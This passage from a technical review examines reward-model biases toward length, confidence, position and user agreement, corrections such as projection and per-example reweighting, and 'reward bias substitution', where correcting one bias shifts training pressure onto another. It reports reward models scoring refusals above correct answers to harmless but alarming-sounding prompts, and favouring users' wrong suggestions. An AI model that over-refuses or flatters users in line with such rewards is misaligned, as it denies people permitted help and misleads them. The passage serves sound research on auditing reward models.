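RM-Bench also labels its prompts by type. The next table shows the gap between easy and hard accuracy before and after patterning, calculated from the averages of five training runs. A positive gap indicates a preference for elaborate responses.

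| Type of prompt | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| Maths | 67.3 | 42.1 |
| Harmful requests | 2.2 | −7.0 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 21.4 | −36.9 |
| All | 45.2 | 17.0 |

The overall gap of 17 points does not describe any of the five types. The correction removed the bias on chat prompts, had no effect on code, and created a strong opposite bias on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On easy items of that type, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, so the model often scored a refusal above a full and correct answer.

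Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the chosen response answered the request and was more than twice as long as the rejected refusal. Patterning had swapped the responses in 27% of these pairs and given them an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers set these pairs' weights to 1 and retrained the model, the drop shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on hard items remained.

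They also tried setting a separate target for each type of prompt. This almost eliminated the drop, but it reduced the gain on hard items from 14.2 to 10.2 points and increased the loss on RewardBench 2 from 1.4 to 4.3 points. Setting separate targets was possible only because the benchmark came with labels. For unlabelled prompts, the developer would first have to find the groups that need their own targets.

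The calibration method of Huang and colleagues, which subtracts one fitted length curve from all scores, gives a similar result. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied it to the reward model FsfairX in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. On RM-Bench, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on easy items and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on hard ones, while overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. On an older benchmark, RewardBench, the same method raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, so a developer who tested only on RewardBench would see an improvement and miss the reversal between easy and hard items.

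Some of the lost accuracy may come from removing preferences that were justified. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier corrections neglected the legitimate influence of length and so made reward models less accurate. They propose an adaptive correction and report that it reduced unnecessary verbosity while improving response quality.

### Length biases in opposite directions

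The direction of a bias can also differ between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model built on the language model DeBERTa and four newer ones. They generated a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer to each of a set of school maths problems. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

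| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Verbosity helped the correct answer by 34 points with DeBERTa and hurt it by 8 to 25 points with the other four models. The average over all five is a drop of about 5 points, which hides how large the effects are and that they differ in direction. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

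Their correction works on the reward model's internal state $h$ at the end of a response. They average the states for verbose answers and for concise ones, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction $p$. They then remove the part of each state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

If the last layer computes the reward as $w \cdot h$ plus a constant, the correction changes the reward by $-(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$, where $p \cdot h$ varies between responses but $w \cdot p$ is the same for all of them. If longer answers have a larger $p \cdot h$ on every prompt, the correction shifts the slope of reward against length in the same direction on every prompt, so it cannot fix a model that rewards length on some prompts and penalises it on others.

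The researchers also applied the correction to RewardBench 2, which contains many kinds of prompt besides maths. It lowered DeBERTa's scores more for longer responses, and the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. It made only small changes to the AllenAI model's scores for responses of up to about 2,000 characters but raised the scores of longer ones, in some cases by 20%, and the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

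Fein and colleagues consider this increase appropriate because the AllenAI model had scored verbose maths answers too low. However, the model's scores on RewardBench 2 already rose with length before the correction. The model may penalise verbosity in maths but favour it elsewhere, in which case the correction repairs the first bias but strengthens the second. Alternatively, the longer responses in RewardBench 2 may be better. The correlation pools all prompts, so it cannot distinguish these explanations, but separate length curves for maths and other prompts could.

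### Biases that persisted after correction

All five reward models were also biased against expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the correction removed nearly all of this penalty. The correction was less successful with position bias (a preference for options in a particular place in a list), which it reduced significantly in only some of the models.

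Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models scored the wrong suggestion above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases. In the AllenAI model, the correction lowered this rate from 50.0% to 36.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% on maths. It also made the model much less likely to accept a correct suggestion on questions it had got wrong, with the rate on maths falling from 96.3% to 27.6%.

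A fifth bias slightly raised or lowered rewards for text in the style of a particular language model, meaning text that model would be especially likely to write. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The researchers do not expect a single linear correction to remove this bias, because style is entangled with content.

### Measuring sensitivity for each training example

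Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure a reward model's sensitivity to style separately for each training pair. Before training, fixed rules create up to six plainer versions of the chosen response, for example by removing Markdown, repetition or overconfident wording. Let $m$ be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $m_k$ be the same difference when plainer version $k$ replaces the chosen response. With $K$ versions, the sensitivity score is

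$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(m_k < 0).$$

The first part is the average size of the change, and the second is the share of plainer versions that score below the rejected response, multiplied by a penalty $\mu$. The pair's training weight is $1 - s$, with a minimum of 0.1. Suppose the original difference is 1.5 points and two plainer versions reduce it to 1.3 and 1.1. The average change is 0.3 and neither version scores below the rejected response, so the weight is 0.7.

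With a reward model built on the language model Qwen3-4B, this method raised accuracy on hard RM-Bench items from 41.3% to 50.0% and on normal items from 74.4% to 78.2%. Accuracy on easy items barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.1%. The mean rose by about 4 points, whereas patterning had mostly traded accuracy on easy items for accuracy on hard ones. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the gain on hard items was smaller, from 49.8% to 54.4%.

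Accuracy on hard items depended heavily on when the researchers calculated the scores. Calculating them once, before training, gave only 38.5%, worse than with no reweighting. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and updating them more and more often raised accuracy to 50.0%. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model has not yet learned its shortcuts before training, so the early scores lower the weights of the wrong examples.

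Another possible reason is that the second part of the formula counts every plainer version that scores below the rejected response, even if the original response did too. An untrained reward model ranks many pairs almost at random, so early in training the formula would penalise many pairs by chance.

The rejected response's reward cancels out of $m - m_k$, which leaves the reward of the original chosen response minus that of its plainer version. This is the change between two points on an individual curve. Taking its absolute value prevents opposite effects from cancelling but discards their direction. If plainer wording lowers the reward of a recipe by 0.5 points and raises the reward of a legal answer by 0.5, both get the same score. The scores therefore cannot show on which prompts elaborate style raises the reward and on which it lowers it.

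Absolute values also make random variation look like sensitivity. If rewording a response changes its reward by 0.2 points up or down at random, the signed changes average to zero, but the absolute changes average 0.2. A developer could avoid both problems by saving the signed differences, since training already computes the rewards. An auditor could then search them for regions without scoring more text.

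### How a measured effect depends on the audit distribution

The audit distribution, meaning the set of prompts and responses that an auditor examines, also affects the result. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the linear formula that best predicts the reward from those features. If $\Phi$ is the list of feature values for a response, the coefficients are

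$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r].$$

Both averages, written $\mathbb{E}$, are taken over the audit distribution, so the same reward model can have a different reliance on length when the audit texts change.

For every 100 words of length, a hypothetical reward model adds 0.1 points to responses that express doubt and subtracts 0.6 points from responses that sound certain. If 90% of the responses in an audit express doubt, the mean slope is 0.03 and length seems to hardly matter. If a chatbot later expresses doubt in only half its responses, the mean slope becomes −0.25, even though the reward model has not changed.

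Reinforcement learning causes such shifts on purpose. The usual training objective favours high rewards but penalises the chatbot for moving too far from the model it started as. The probabilities that best satisfy this objective are

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probabilities and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 1 and two responses start out equally likely, a lead of 2 points makes one of them 7.4 times as likely as the other. Training thus concentrates on high-scoring responses, including some that may be rare in the audit data.

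### A length penalty that changed more than length

Features of a response are often correlated, so training against one can affect others. Lamparth and colleagues call it "reward bias substitution" when a correction reduces the bias it targets but shifts training pressure to another feature, without improving true quality.

To test for this, they trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and ran the training four times with each penalty. The table compares no penalty with the 8-point penalty.

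| Measure of the trained chatbot | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the chatbot also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so an audit that used only those questions would have found no harm.

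Confidence may have risen because expressions of doubt take up words, and the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to score direct answers higher anyway. Accuracy could have fallen for a separate reason, since a shorter answer leaves less room for working out the facts. The experiment does not separate the two effects. The penalty did not significantly change how often the chatbot gave in to a user's opinion, so not every bias became worse.

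### Why the original audit can miss the harm

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on the original audit data can reliably detect substitution. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and audit data, but different starting chatbots. After training, the correction succeeds in one case. In the other three, it improves quality but shifts another bias, replaces one bias with another, or removes so much that quality falls. Any score calculated from the audit data is the same in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the audit. The auditor can tell the cases apart by measuring quality and the other unwanted features on responses from chatbots trained with and without the correction.

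The researchers also found a less extreme failure when they used Huang and colleagues' calibration to pick the best of several responses. With all prompts pooled, the calibration reduced the mean absolute correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the correlations for the four newer models ended up negative, and three were larger in magnitude than before the correction. On a set of maths problems, all five correlations became positive instead.

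Published studies rarely include the measurements needed to rule out such problems. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting reward biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. In five of the papers, quality fell in at least one setting, counting the reviewers' retests. Another 12 reported better quality after training but did not report what happened to a defined set of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the trained model's responses.

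### Repeating the audit on the trained model's responses

Individual curves from a fixed audit set have the same limitation. Each curve shows how the score changes when one feature varies and the rest of the response stays constant, but training changes other features too. Training can also move the feature beyond the range that the audit tested. If the reward rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, an audit that stops at 300 words cannot show the fall, which matters once the chatbot writes 400-word answers.

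Individual curves still give more warning than an average. If they are nearly parallel across a wide variety of responses, their shape depends little on the rest of the text and is more likely to hold for new responses. If they differ, the average can change as soon as the mix of responses does. An auditor who has found the regions can recalculate the average for a new mix, as in the example with doubtful and certain responses. This works only if the new responses resemble those already in the regions, so the auditor has to check it with new curves:

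1. Draw the curves on the original audit set, and record the regions and the range of each feature.
2. Train one chatbot with the original reward model and another with the corrected one. If this costs too much, use each reward model to pick the best of many responses from the same chatbot.
3. Collect new responses to the audit prompts from both versions.
4. Compare their length, confidence and agreement with the user. Check their accuracy without using either reward model.
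5. Draw new curves around these responses with both reward models, and extend the grid if the responses have become longer or shorter.
6. Compare the average curve and heterogeneity of each region with the original results.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two different starting models, because the outcome can depend on which one the developer trains. If the developer corrects the reward model again, the new version needs its own audit, because training on its scores will lead the chatbot to give different responses.
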